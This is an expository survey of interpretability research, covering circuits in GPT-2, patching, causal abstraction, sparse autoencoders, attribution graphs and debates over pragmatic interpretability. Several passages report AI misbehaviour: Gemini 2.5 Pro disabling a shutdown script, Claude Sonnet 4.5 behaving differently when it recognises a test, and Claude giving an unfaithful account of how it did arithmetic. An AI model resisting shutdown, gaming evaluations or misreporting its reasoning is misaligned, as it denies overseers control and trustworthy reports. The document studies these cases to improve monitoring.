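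Two facts about transformers make the project more plausible. Each layer adds its output to a token's list of activations, called the residual stream, so that list is always a sum of contributions from identifiable parts. And an attention head uses separate weights to determine where it looks and what it copies. It computes a query q at the current token and a key k at every token up to that point, and the attention fractions depend on how well they match:

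$$\alpha_{ts}\propto \exp(q_t\cdot k_s)$$

A researcher can therefore study the looking and the copying separately. Elhage and colleagues did so in models with at most two layers and only attention heads. Real transformers also have layers of ordinary neurons, called MLP layers, and the researchers reported much less success in understanding those.

### Changing one part at a time

The simplest experiment, ablation, removes a part of the network and measures how the output changes. Setting the part's activations to zero is often a bad way to remove it. Suppose an activation is 11 when a name has occurred twice and 9 when it hasn't, and later layers respond to how far it is from 10. Those layers have never received a zero, so the model may break for reasons unrelated to names. Mean ablation substitutes the average, 10, which removes the information about repetition but keeps the constant baseline.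 The average has to come from a suitable mix of sentences, because if they all repeat a name, it will be 11 and the ablation will remove nothing.

Activation patching substitutes a value from a different run of the model. For one attention head and the Mary sentence, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the same grammar and three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save the head's output.
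3. Run the Mary sentence again, replace the head's output with the saved one, and let the later layers recompute.
4. Record the new difference. A large fall means that the head was supplying something about the names that the model needed.

A head can affect the answer directly or by influencing a later head. To separate these effects, Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). This method sends the replacement only to a chosen destination. They first looked for the heads that directly changed the final scores, then for the heads that influenced those, and continued backwards towards the input.

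### How GPT-2 small gets to "Mary"

On more than 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference in score was 3.56, which corresponds to making "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. They attributed these steps to seven groups of attention heads.

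| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went", just after the first "John" | Record that the preceding word was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | Look back at the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Find "went" through the record left there, and also signal where the first "John" is |
| S-inhibition heads (4) | The final "to" | Look at the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" |
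| Name mover heads (3) | The final "to" | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads (2) | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover heads (8) | The final "to" | Take over the copying if the name movers fail |

The evidence for the name movers is good. Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's copying weights and checked whether the same name came out among the top five tokens. For the name movers, it did more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers patched the path from the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John". The researchers only speculate about why the negative heads exist, perhaps to limit the loss from confident mistakes.

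Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers at once reduced the difference between the two names by only 5%, because backup heads that normally do something else began to copy "Mary". Someone who relied on that ablation alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues therefore set three criteria. Let F be the average difference in score between the two names, M the whole model, and C the circuit, run with everything outside it mean-ablated. They call the circuit faithful if |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46, and the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. But a smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came within 0.1, so it scored better on faithfulness even though it was a less complete account of the model.

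Completeness is meant to catch this. It requires that the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same heads, for any set K of heads in the circuit:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|\ \text{is small}$$

Suppose a model contains two copies of a mechanism, either of which is enough, and a researcher finds only one. The resulting circuit looks faithful, but if the researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, only the model still answers correctly. The circuit of Wang and colleagues passed this kind of test when they removed heads at random or in whole groups, while a smaller circuit failed. But when they searched head by head for the set whose removal would produce the largest gap between circuit and model, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original performance. Their circuit did about as badly on that search as the smaller one.

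Minimality requires each head to affect the result after at least one set of other heads has been removed. All the heads passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original difference.

Wang and colleagues also tried repeating both names in the prompt by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, although, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit. The result also shows a gap in the three-step algorithm, which would discard both names and have nothing to output, whereas the model still preferred "Mary" about three times out of four.

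The neuron layers are another gap in the explanation. The model still performed well when any single one after the first was ablated, but it could not do the task when all of them were. The circuit also explains only the choice between two names. "Mary" had an average probability of 49%, so a good deal of the probability went to other words. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies the same model's errors on this task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%, presumably because it counts an answer as correct only if "Mary" beats every other word.

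### Testing the description as well as the parts

A circuit could meet all three criteria even if every description in the table were wrong, because the criteria only concern which heads are in the circuit. Wang and colleagues tested some descriptions separately. They claim, for example, that duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had other names in the same positions, and little changed. Substituting outputs that signalled a different position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

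Two formal standards extend this kind of test to a whole explanation. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford proposed causal abstraction in 2021. The researcher writes down an algorithm H and says which place L in the network N holds each of its variables Z. They then take two inputs, a base b and a source s, and copy the value for s into the run on b, both in the network and in the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the two outputs agree for every such pair:

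$$N_{L\leftarrow L(s)}(b)=H_{Z\leftarrow Z(s)}(b)$$

In practice, researchers report the percentage of pairs for which they agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, x, y and z, and someone claims that it first adds x and y and stores the result at L. Let the base input be 1, 2, 3 and the source input be 4, 5, 9. For the source, x + y is 9, so copying the value at L from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 3 = 12. If L actually holds y + z, which is 14 for the source, the output will be 1 + 14 = 15. Ablating L would spoil the answer in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them.

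Redwood Research, the laboratory where Wang and colleagues did their work, published causal scrubbing in December 2022. It tests what an explanation treats as irrelevant. If L holds only x + y, then the researcher should be able to replace its activations for 1, 2, 3 with those for 3, 0, 8, since x + y is 3 for both, and still get 6. If L also holds a trace of the third number, the output will shift. Causal scrubbing makes such replacements throughout the network, working back from the output, and fills the parts that the explanation leaves out with activations from random inputs. The usual score is

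$$\frac{\text{loss}_{\text{random}}-\text{loss}_{\text{scrubbed}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{random}}-\text{loss}_{\text{model}}}$$

where the random loss is what remains after shuffling the model's outputs among its inputs. A score of 1 means that the replacements did no harm on average. Redwood's first simple account of induction heads in a small model did poorly, and its researchers had to add detail before the score improved. Both standards demand a hypothesis precise enough to compute with, which is a real advance on a diagram with labels, although a rival hypothesis may pass as well.

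### Smaller pieces than heads and neurons

Heads and neurons may be the wrong parts to describe in the first place. Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five unrelated meanings each, one weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They also found a neuron that detected cars cleanly, while the next layer spread the same information over neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it lets a network store more features than it has neurons. (In 2026 researchers were again disputing how illegible single neurons really are.)

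A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition. It converts a list of activations a into a much longer list f, in which nearly all entries are zero, and then rebuilds a from it:

$$f=\max(0,\,W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d f+b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

so the rebuilt activations should be accurate and the entries of f few and small. Suppose that in a layer with two activations, "cat" has the direction (1, 0), "car" (0, 1) and "dog" (0.6, 0.8). The activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean one unit of dog, or 0.6 of cat and 0.8 of car. The penalty is 1 for the first description and 1.4 for the second, so the autoencoder prefers the dog. To name a real feature, researchers read the texts on which its entry is largest.

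If the picture did show a cat and a car, this answer would be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue more generally, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, that anyone who uses the method has already accepted the theory that features are directions and that few are active at once. Autoencoders also find readable features in untrained networks, so readability alone is weak support for that theory.

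A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which are meant to do that for a single prompt. They first trained a relative of the autoencoder, called a transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's neuron layers through a sparse list of features. Then they built a copy of the model that used the transcoder in place of those layers, fixed its attention fractions at the values from the real run, and added corrections wherever the copy was off. In this copy, feature i contributes to a later feature j in proportion to its own activation:

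$$\text{contribution of } i \text{ to } j = f_i\,w_{ij}$$

Here w is the sum of the weights along all the paths between the two. The graph's points are features, and its arrows are contributions. The researchers deleted the weak arrows, grouped similar features by hand, and checked the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

*J-Space* (2026), a popular article about later work at Anthropic, recalls that the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found hidden multi-step reasoning, planning in poetry, and circuits that serve several languages. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for words that could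 end that line were already active.

The graph for 36 + 59 had one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the standard method of carrying the one. This is a clear case of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and nobody could have discovered the mismatch by asking the model or its users.

The researchers judged that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and wrote that even their successful examples captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the attention fractions were fixed, the graphs also left out why a head attended to one word rather than another. For the Mary sentence, such a graph could show the name being copied, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John", which was the part Wang and colleagues worked hardest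 to explain.

### Words that a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, looks for intermediate steps without a transcoder. For each layer, it averages the effect of a small change in activations on the final layer, at the same token and all later ones, over a thousand prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

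These are the same kind of gradients that early saliency maps used, but taken from an inner layer and averaged over many texts. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words that the activations make the model more likely to produce, now or later. J-space is the researchers' name for whatever a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can express.

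One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared on the list, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

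In a stronger experiment, they found directions for the hidden step by averaging activations, without using J, and split each direction into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variance. Swapping it gave the expected answer on 61% of trials. Swapping the rest gave the expected answer on 28%, or 6% when they held the J-space part fixed. A probe could have decoded the hidden step from either part, and its accuracy wouldn't have shown which one the answer depended on.

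They also gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as an author in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model evidently has another way of using the same information that doesn't go through the J-space.

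Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes four questions about France that all got the right answer for China after one swap. But in the full study, which covered 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double the strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. The method also depends on single tokens, so it can miss ideas that take several. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outsider to write, treats the J-space as an approximation to the model's real working space.

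The J-space work identifies the variables of an algorithm and tests them by swapping them, much as causal abstraction requires. It doesn't trace the algorithm through heads and weights. It can show that 21, 42 and 49 appear in that order as Opus 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but not which parts of the network double the 21. The circuit researchers of 2021 hoped for more than this, but the models it studies are far larger than GPT-2 small.

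### Mechanisms in biology and in networks

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the approach by comparing it to the life sciences. To explain what an organism can do, biologists divide the ability into simpler functions, work out which part performs each, and put the parts back together to see whether they produce the ability. The curve detectors fit this pattern. Researchers described a circuit of about 50,000 weights in a few sentences, and put the parts back together in the version with hand-set weights.

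The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that separate explanations of individual outputs never add up to this. Their example is CLIP, an image model that called an apple a phone if someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. A saliency map would highlight the label but not explain why the model relied on it. Researchers studying the model's insides found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which explains the mistake and lets people predict others like it.

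The most obvious objection is that nobody can inspect 175 billion weights. Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur and that a fairly abstract description is often enough. That is reasonable, but their main example covers only the early layers of an image model, so it can't show that the method will explain the behaviours people worry about. To the objection that humans may lack the right concepts, they answer that scientists often invent new ones. Some critics point out that biologists still don't understand the brain. Kästner and Crook think networks should be easier to understand, because researchers know every weight and can perform any experiment. They accept that the work takes a lot of resources and may only be worthwhile where failure would be serious.

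Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to define this kind of explanation precisely, requiring it to be model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. The Mary circuit is a good test of all four requirements.

A model-level explanation concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as the rule that picks a word from the network's probabilities or the tools an assistant can call. The Mary circuit meets this criterion. A perfect account of a model inside a company's AI agent would too, but that account might not explain what the agent does.

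An ontic explanation refers to things that are really in the model, not useful fictions that help someone predict what it does. Attention heads clearly qualify. It's less certain whether features do, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare them to subatomic particles, which physicists had to propose before they could find them.

An explanation is falsifiable if it makes predictions that could fail, such as the one about repeating both names. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats falsifiability as necessary for any scientific explanation.

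A causal-mechanistic explanation follows a continuous chain of causes from input to output. It isn't enough to give a correlation, a general law or the purpose of a part. This is the hardest condition for the Mary circuit to meet, because Wang and colleagues don't know why the S-inhibition heads look at the second "John" or what the neuron layers contribute. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow no unexplained gaps in the chain, so by their definition the field's best-known circuit is still incomplete as an explanation.

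They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, which is what the 87% reported by Wang and colleagues measures. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. For example, two programs that sort a list by different methods always give the same result, so each is a perfectly behaviourally faithful explanation of the other even though it misdescribes how the other works.

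## Usefulness as the test of an explanation

How good an explanation needs to be depends on what someone wants to do with it. A description of one sorting program is enough to predict what a different one will output, but not to find out why that one is slow. Researchers from every tradition described so far have therefore adopted the standard that an explanation counts if it lets someone do something they could not do otherwise.

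The best argument for this standard is that it allows comparisons between different kinds of explanation. Saliency maps and circuits have no common scale of faithfulness, but a hospital could give each to its radiologists and count how many of the model's mistakes they catch with it. The standard also helps researchers avoid fooling themselves. They can easily find a pleasing but false story in a picture of activations, but a repair based on that story will usually fail. And most people want explanations for practical reasons. A doctor needs to know when to overrule a model, and an engineer needs to know what to change.

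The "could not do otherwise" condition is the hardest to meet. If adding one sentence to the prompt changes a model's behaviour as well as intervening on its activations does, the intervention may still be interesting, but it wasn't needed to change the behaviour.

### From real tasks to formal measures

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, begin by asking when anyone needs an explanation. Nobody needs one for a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because the problem is well studied and people trust the results. Explanations become necessary when people can't write down everything they want from a system. A lender may want a fair model but have no complete definition of fairness, and nobody can list every situation in which a car might crash. An explanation can help people notice what the definition or the list left out.

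Researchers can test whether an explanation succeeds, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described three levels of testing. The examples here are for a model that grades knee x-rays.

| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Radiologists diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers compare their errors |
| Human-grounded | Any people, doing a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the model's grade |
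| Functionally-grounded | Nobody | A program counts how many inputs each explanation mentions |

Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they measure what people want. They are also slow and specific to one application, and the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) found that language researchers rarely attempt them. Functionally-grounded tests take little effort, and they produce most of the numbers that communities use to compare their methods, including ROAR's accuracy curves and the 87% for the Mary circuit.

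A formal measure is useful for this purpose only if it tracks what happens when people do real tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim described identifying such measures as an open problem. They imagined a table with a row for every real task, a column for every method, and the measured performance in each cell. Each cell requires a full experiment, but researchers could use the table to learn which tasks need similar explanations.

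### Predicting what a model will do

A common human-grounded test is simulation. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the model's output for a changed input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, noticed that earlier studies had made forward simulation too easy, because a LIME explanation usually reveals the model prediction that people are asked to guess. They therefore gave people explanations for some examples and tested them on others. They also chose test cases on which the model was right half the time, so that participants couldn't succeed by working out the correct label.

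Their participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new ones. The student then reviewed the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new ones again. One model judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other judged from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation, including prototypes, which show the known case the model treats as most similar.

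Before seeing any explanations, students predicted the model correctly 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on income. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points (±9) on income but by only one point on reviews. Prototypes raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with a similar margin of error. The LIME result on income and the prototype result were the only statistically significant ones among 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected by chance. Nobody studied the examples twice without explanations, so practice may also account for some of the improvement.

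Students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped. The students gave some of their highest ratings to a combination of several methods, which brought no clear benefit. A developer who only asks users whether they like an explanation would probably choose the wrong one.

Because such studies are expensive, some researchers now use a language model in place of the person. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can bypass the explanations. For example, a capable simulator might predict another model's answer from the question alone, and a high score would then reflect the simulator's ability rather than the quality of the explanation.

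### Flaws that nobody mentioned

Catching a model that relies on a shortcut, as LIME did with the newsgroup headers, would be a more valuable use of an explanation than predicting ordinary outputs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can catch such a model without being told which shortcut to look for. The researchers included Been Kim, who helped define the three levels and invent TCAV.

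They planted a cue in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. Then they checked that the trained model relied on it. Adding the cue to other images had to move more than 85% of them into that class, while for a normal model the figure had to be below 10%.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag will mostly look at explanations of images without one, so the researchers compared the flawed and normal models' explanations on such images. Explanations that look alike can't reveal the flaw, and none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the two models. When the researchers knew the cue and tested images that contained it, they could detect the tag and the stripes with attribution methods and TCAV, but they had less success with the blur. Attribution maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that a normal model relied on the cue.

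In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or just the predictions. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. TCAV was the only type of explanation that helped people detect the classifier's reliance on such cues, and it helped only when people had been warned and the cues were visible.

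TCAV can test only concepts that someone supplies, so it succeeded here by confirming a suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some may be effective. This doesn't contradict the study with people, because a formal measure may detect differences too subtle for a person to notice.

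### Sparse autoencoders against simple methods

Researchers studying models' internals began using similar tests in 2025. In these tests, the users were engineers who wanted to detect or control something, and the alternative to an explanation was usually a technique that required fewer resources.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in two of Google's Gemma models. For each task they sampled 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had another language model write examples with and without each concept. One of the simplest methods, difference-in-means, gets a direction w from a difference of averages, as the sleeper-agent probe did:

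$$w=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h\;-\;\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h$$

Here H⁺ contains the activations from examples with the concept, and H⁻ contains those from examples without it. The size of h·w indicates whether the concept is present, and adding a multiple of w to the activations pushes the model towards the concept.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an ordinary instruction and include the concept in its answer. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that mentioned the concept in every sentence but ignored the instruction scored 0 overall.

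Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model). For detection, difference-in-means was among the best methods. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from the labels of autoencoder features. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction from labelled examples for both tasks. It did well on both, so the results don't show that working with activations is pointless.

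The comparison put autoencoders at somewhat of a disadvantage. The other methods learned from examples labelled for each concept, while the autoencoder relied on a feature that an automatic system had named, perhaps wrongly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to choose and name the features, and autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters. This suggests that many of the features were usable but badly labelled. But this approach requires labelled data, and the main attraction of autoencoders was that they didn't need it. Fine-tuning also ranked below prompting in the original comparison.

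In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoders did worse than linear probes at recognising harmful requests of kinds absent from the training data. They had expected readable features to generalise better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the comparison on 113 datasets, also tested autoencoders on two tasks that seemed to suit them especially well, spotting spurious correlations and finding poor-quality data. Simple methods did about as well on both. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers say they had wanted autoencoders to do better and were "initially tricked by promising results". The autoencoders' apparent advantage kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a good alternative.

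### Google DeepMind changes course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders rebuilt activations with a given number of active features. New designs improved accuracy, but nobody knew what the improvement would make possible. In December 2025, the team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* why it no longer aimed to reverse engineer models completely.

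Part of the reason was disappointment with existing methods. Autoencoders still left out a significant share of the activations, and backup components like those in the Mary circuit made interventions hard to interpret. The methods also handled long reasoning and tool use badly, and important behaviour increasingly involved both. But models had also become more interesting to study, because some now cheated on tasks or behaved differently when they recognised a test. This gave researchers real examples of problems that had once been hypothetical. The team's main aim was for artificial general intelligence to arrive safely, so it wanted results within about ten years, preferably much sooner.

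Under the new approach, a project starts from a "North Star" (a goal that matters for safety) and a proxy task on which researchers can measure progress today. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers may also explore out of curiosity, but the team suggests stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would confirm any insight.

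Its main example comes from Anthropic. In alignment tests before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour fell to 0%, but the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers derived a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They understood little of what went on inside the model, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple direction.

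In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's reasoning but never looked at its activations. They guessed that the model was confused about which instruction took priority, and when they stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

The Google DeepMind team still recommends autoencoders for finding things that nobody thought to look for, and credits them with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The team also wants some ambitious work to continue, but argues that the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good by working on practical problems, and that ambitious methods should also have to show results on tasks.

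### Results that lead to action

In May 2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a general proposal. It calls research actionable if it gives people insights that lead them to act differently, for some purpose outside interpretability. Its twelve authors come from several of the communities and include Saphra, Wiegreffe and Mosbach. They were responding to doubts like those described in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* by Potts (2025), who wrote that people still reacted to the field's growing list of successes with anything from scepticism to dismissal.

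Orgad and colleagues rate research by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. The Mary circuit scores low on both, though they value it as groundwork for others. The AlphaZero study that taught grandmasters new concepts scores high, as does Anthropic's use of activations in a safety audit. Some benefits take years to appear. For example, the discovery of induction heads influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of non-transformer language model.

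Some researchers want the field to compare interpretability methods with prompting and fine-tuning, not only with each other, and to check that repairing a model leaves its other abilities intact. They say the field seldom rewards this work. Reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering, and other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas, not because the papers changed how they train or test models. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who thought the work was not actionable enough.

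The standard could well discourage research whose use nobody can yet foresee. David Bau, who led the work on Network Dissection, defended curiosity on these grounds in December 2025. Orgad and colleagues accept the point and don't demand that every project have an immediate application. That makes their proposal easier to agree with but leaves open how much unapplied work the field should support, which is what people disagree about.

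### What a good score can hide

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, replied to Google DeepMind within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares testing a model from outside, where each experiment answers one question, to debugging a program by making it print a few values. A proper debugger shows the program's whole state, and programmers who start using one often discover that some of their assumptions were wrong. By this argument, a tool that performs well on chosen tasks may miss problems nobody thought to test for. The study by Adebayo and colleagues partly supports this worry, because people caught the planted flaw only after a hint. It didn't test circuits, so it doesn't show that they would have done better.

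Gao also argues that understanding why a fix works helps people predict when it will stop working. Someone who repairs software by changing settings until the fault disappears won't know which update will bring it back. This matters for safety because future models may differ greatly from the ones researchers tested their tools on.

Gao rejects the complaint that ambitious work has no measure of progress, saying that it has some measures so strict that every existing method scores zero and weaker ones on which it is improving. One recent approach trains new models with very few connections. It explains behaviours about as complex as the Mary task with half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the Mary circuit has more than two dozen heads of 64 channels each. But these models were built to be easy to understand, so the result is weaker evidence about the models that people use.

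One commenter on Gao's post objected that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even a correct answer to one question about the model would need an argument that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. The commenter also asked how Gao's approach would differ from the pragmatic one if Gao would settle for answers that are merely more reliable. Gao's goal of full understanding, taken literally, does seem hard to defend, but more reliable answers could still be very valuable.

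Other critics were more worried about what the pragmatic approach would do to the field. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the practical effects of their theories. The team conceded in an appendix that undirected research might produce the most important insights, but said that researchers already do more of it than they should because they enjoy it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if every method has to beat easier alternatives that never look inside the model, researchers will keep the methods that improve the score, whether or not those methods improve anyone's understanding.

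Joshi and colleagues make the most precise objection, which is that success on a proxy task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out other internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy and fail on the goal. For example, a lie detector that responds to deception would get the same score as one that responds only to the kinds of sentence in the test set. They see the failure of autoencoder probes on new kinds of data as a case of this problem, because the training data never determined which features ought to carry over. Google DeepMind similarly warns that a detector may catch only models that openly state their plan to lie. It recommends continually trying to break the proxy and replacing it when it stops tracking the goal. Joshi and colleagues also want researchers to state beforehand which assumptions have to hold.

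In the Sonnet 4.5 case, Google DeepMind mentions that several directions stopped the model from saying it was in a test, but that not all of them made it misbehave more. Judged by what the model said, these directions were equally successful, yet they would have led to different conclusions about its safety. Deciding which conclusion to believe requires knowing more about what each direction changes inside the model. The subtraction was clearly useful because it exposed a problem that the normal tests had missed, and it seemed to make this kind of understanding unnecessary. But the 8% figure is hard to interpret without it.

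### Evidence that would decide between them

Barez and colleagues list when mechanistic understanding is necessary among the field's open problems. Experiments could settle some of the disagreement, and the design of Adebayo and colleagues is a good start. One group would plant flaws in some modern language models and leave others alone. Teams with equal time would then look for problems, some with only prompts and simple probes and others with circuits and feature graphs as well. Researchers have already run similar exercises, trying to extract a hidden goal from a model, but they knew there was a goal to find. To test Gao's argument, the teams must not know what sort of flaw to expect, or whether there is one. If the teams using circuits and feature graphs found more real flaws without raising more false alarms, that would be strong evidence for ambitious work.

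The question about future models needs a longer experiment. Researchers could choose a set of monitoring and steering tools, some with a tested account of why they work and some chosen only for their scores. They would record when they expect each tool to fail, then apply it unchanged to the next generation of models. Gao and Joshi and colleagues should expect the tools with an account to fail less often, or at least to fail where the account predicted. If scores on today's proxies predicted performance just as well, researchers would have little practical reason to insist on the account.

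The pragmatic approach is meant to help with current models, so repeated failures on the next generation would be direct evidence against it. The ambitious approach depends partly on methods that don't exist yet, so its defenders could reasonably answer a poor result in 2027 by saying that the work wasn't finished. Their position would be easier to test if they said in advance which flaws their methods should be able to find, and by when.

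## Whether information that is present is also used

Predicting when a monitoring tool will fail requires knowing what it depends on. A probe for harmful requests may rely on the information the model uses to decide whether to refuse, or only on something that usually accompanies that information. In the second case, the probe's warnings can stop matching the model's refusals when people phrase their requests differently.

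In 2026, Barez and colleagues still think it important to be careful about what one infers from the presence of information in a network. The communities disagree about whether an explanation must also identify a cause, and about which cause. A loan applicant wants to know which part of the application caused the refusal. A probing researcher may want to know whether decoded information affects the output at all. A circuit researcher also asks which parts of the network pass the information on, and won't accept an effect that runs through parts the model doesn't normally use.

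### Pearl's ladder

The computer scientist Judea Pearl places causal questions on a ladder of three rungs. Evidence from one rung doesn't settle a question on a higher one. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that refuses some requests but sometimes complies when given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals.

| Rung | Question | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't support |
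|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do a layer's activations predict refusal? | Refusal is decodable from this layer | The layer represents or computes refusal |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt on which the jailbreak worked, what change would have made the model refuse? | This change would have caused refusal in this run | The same change works on other prompts |

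An association between activations h and refusal y means only that p(y | h) differs from p(y). An earlier layer might detect violent vocabulary, pass this on to the layer in question, and trigger the refusal by another route. The activations would then predict refusal without affecting it. An intervention rules this out because the researcher sets the activations to some value h̃ instead of waiting to see what they are. It compares

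$$p\big(y \mid do(h:=\tilde h)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad p(y)$$

where "do" stands for setting the value. A difference shows that the activations can affect refusal. Other parts of the network might be able to do the same, so it doesn't show that the model needs this one.

Intervention experiments also usually measure average effects. If a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful prompts before an edit and 60 after it, the edit may have added 20 refusals and removed none, or added 40 and removed 20. The second case would matter a lot to anyone who relied on the original refusals.

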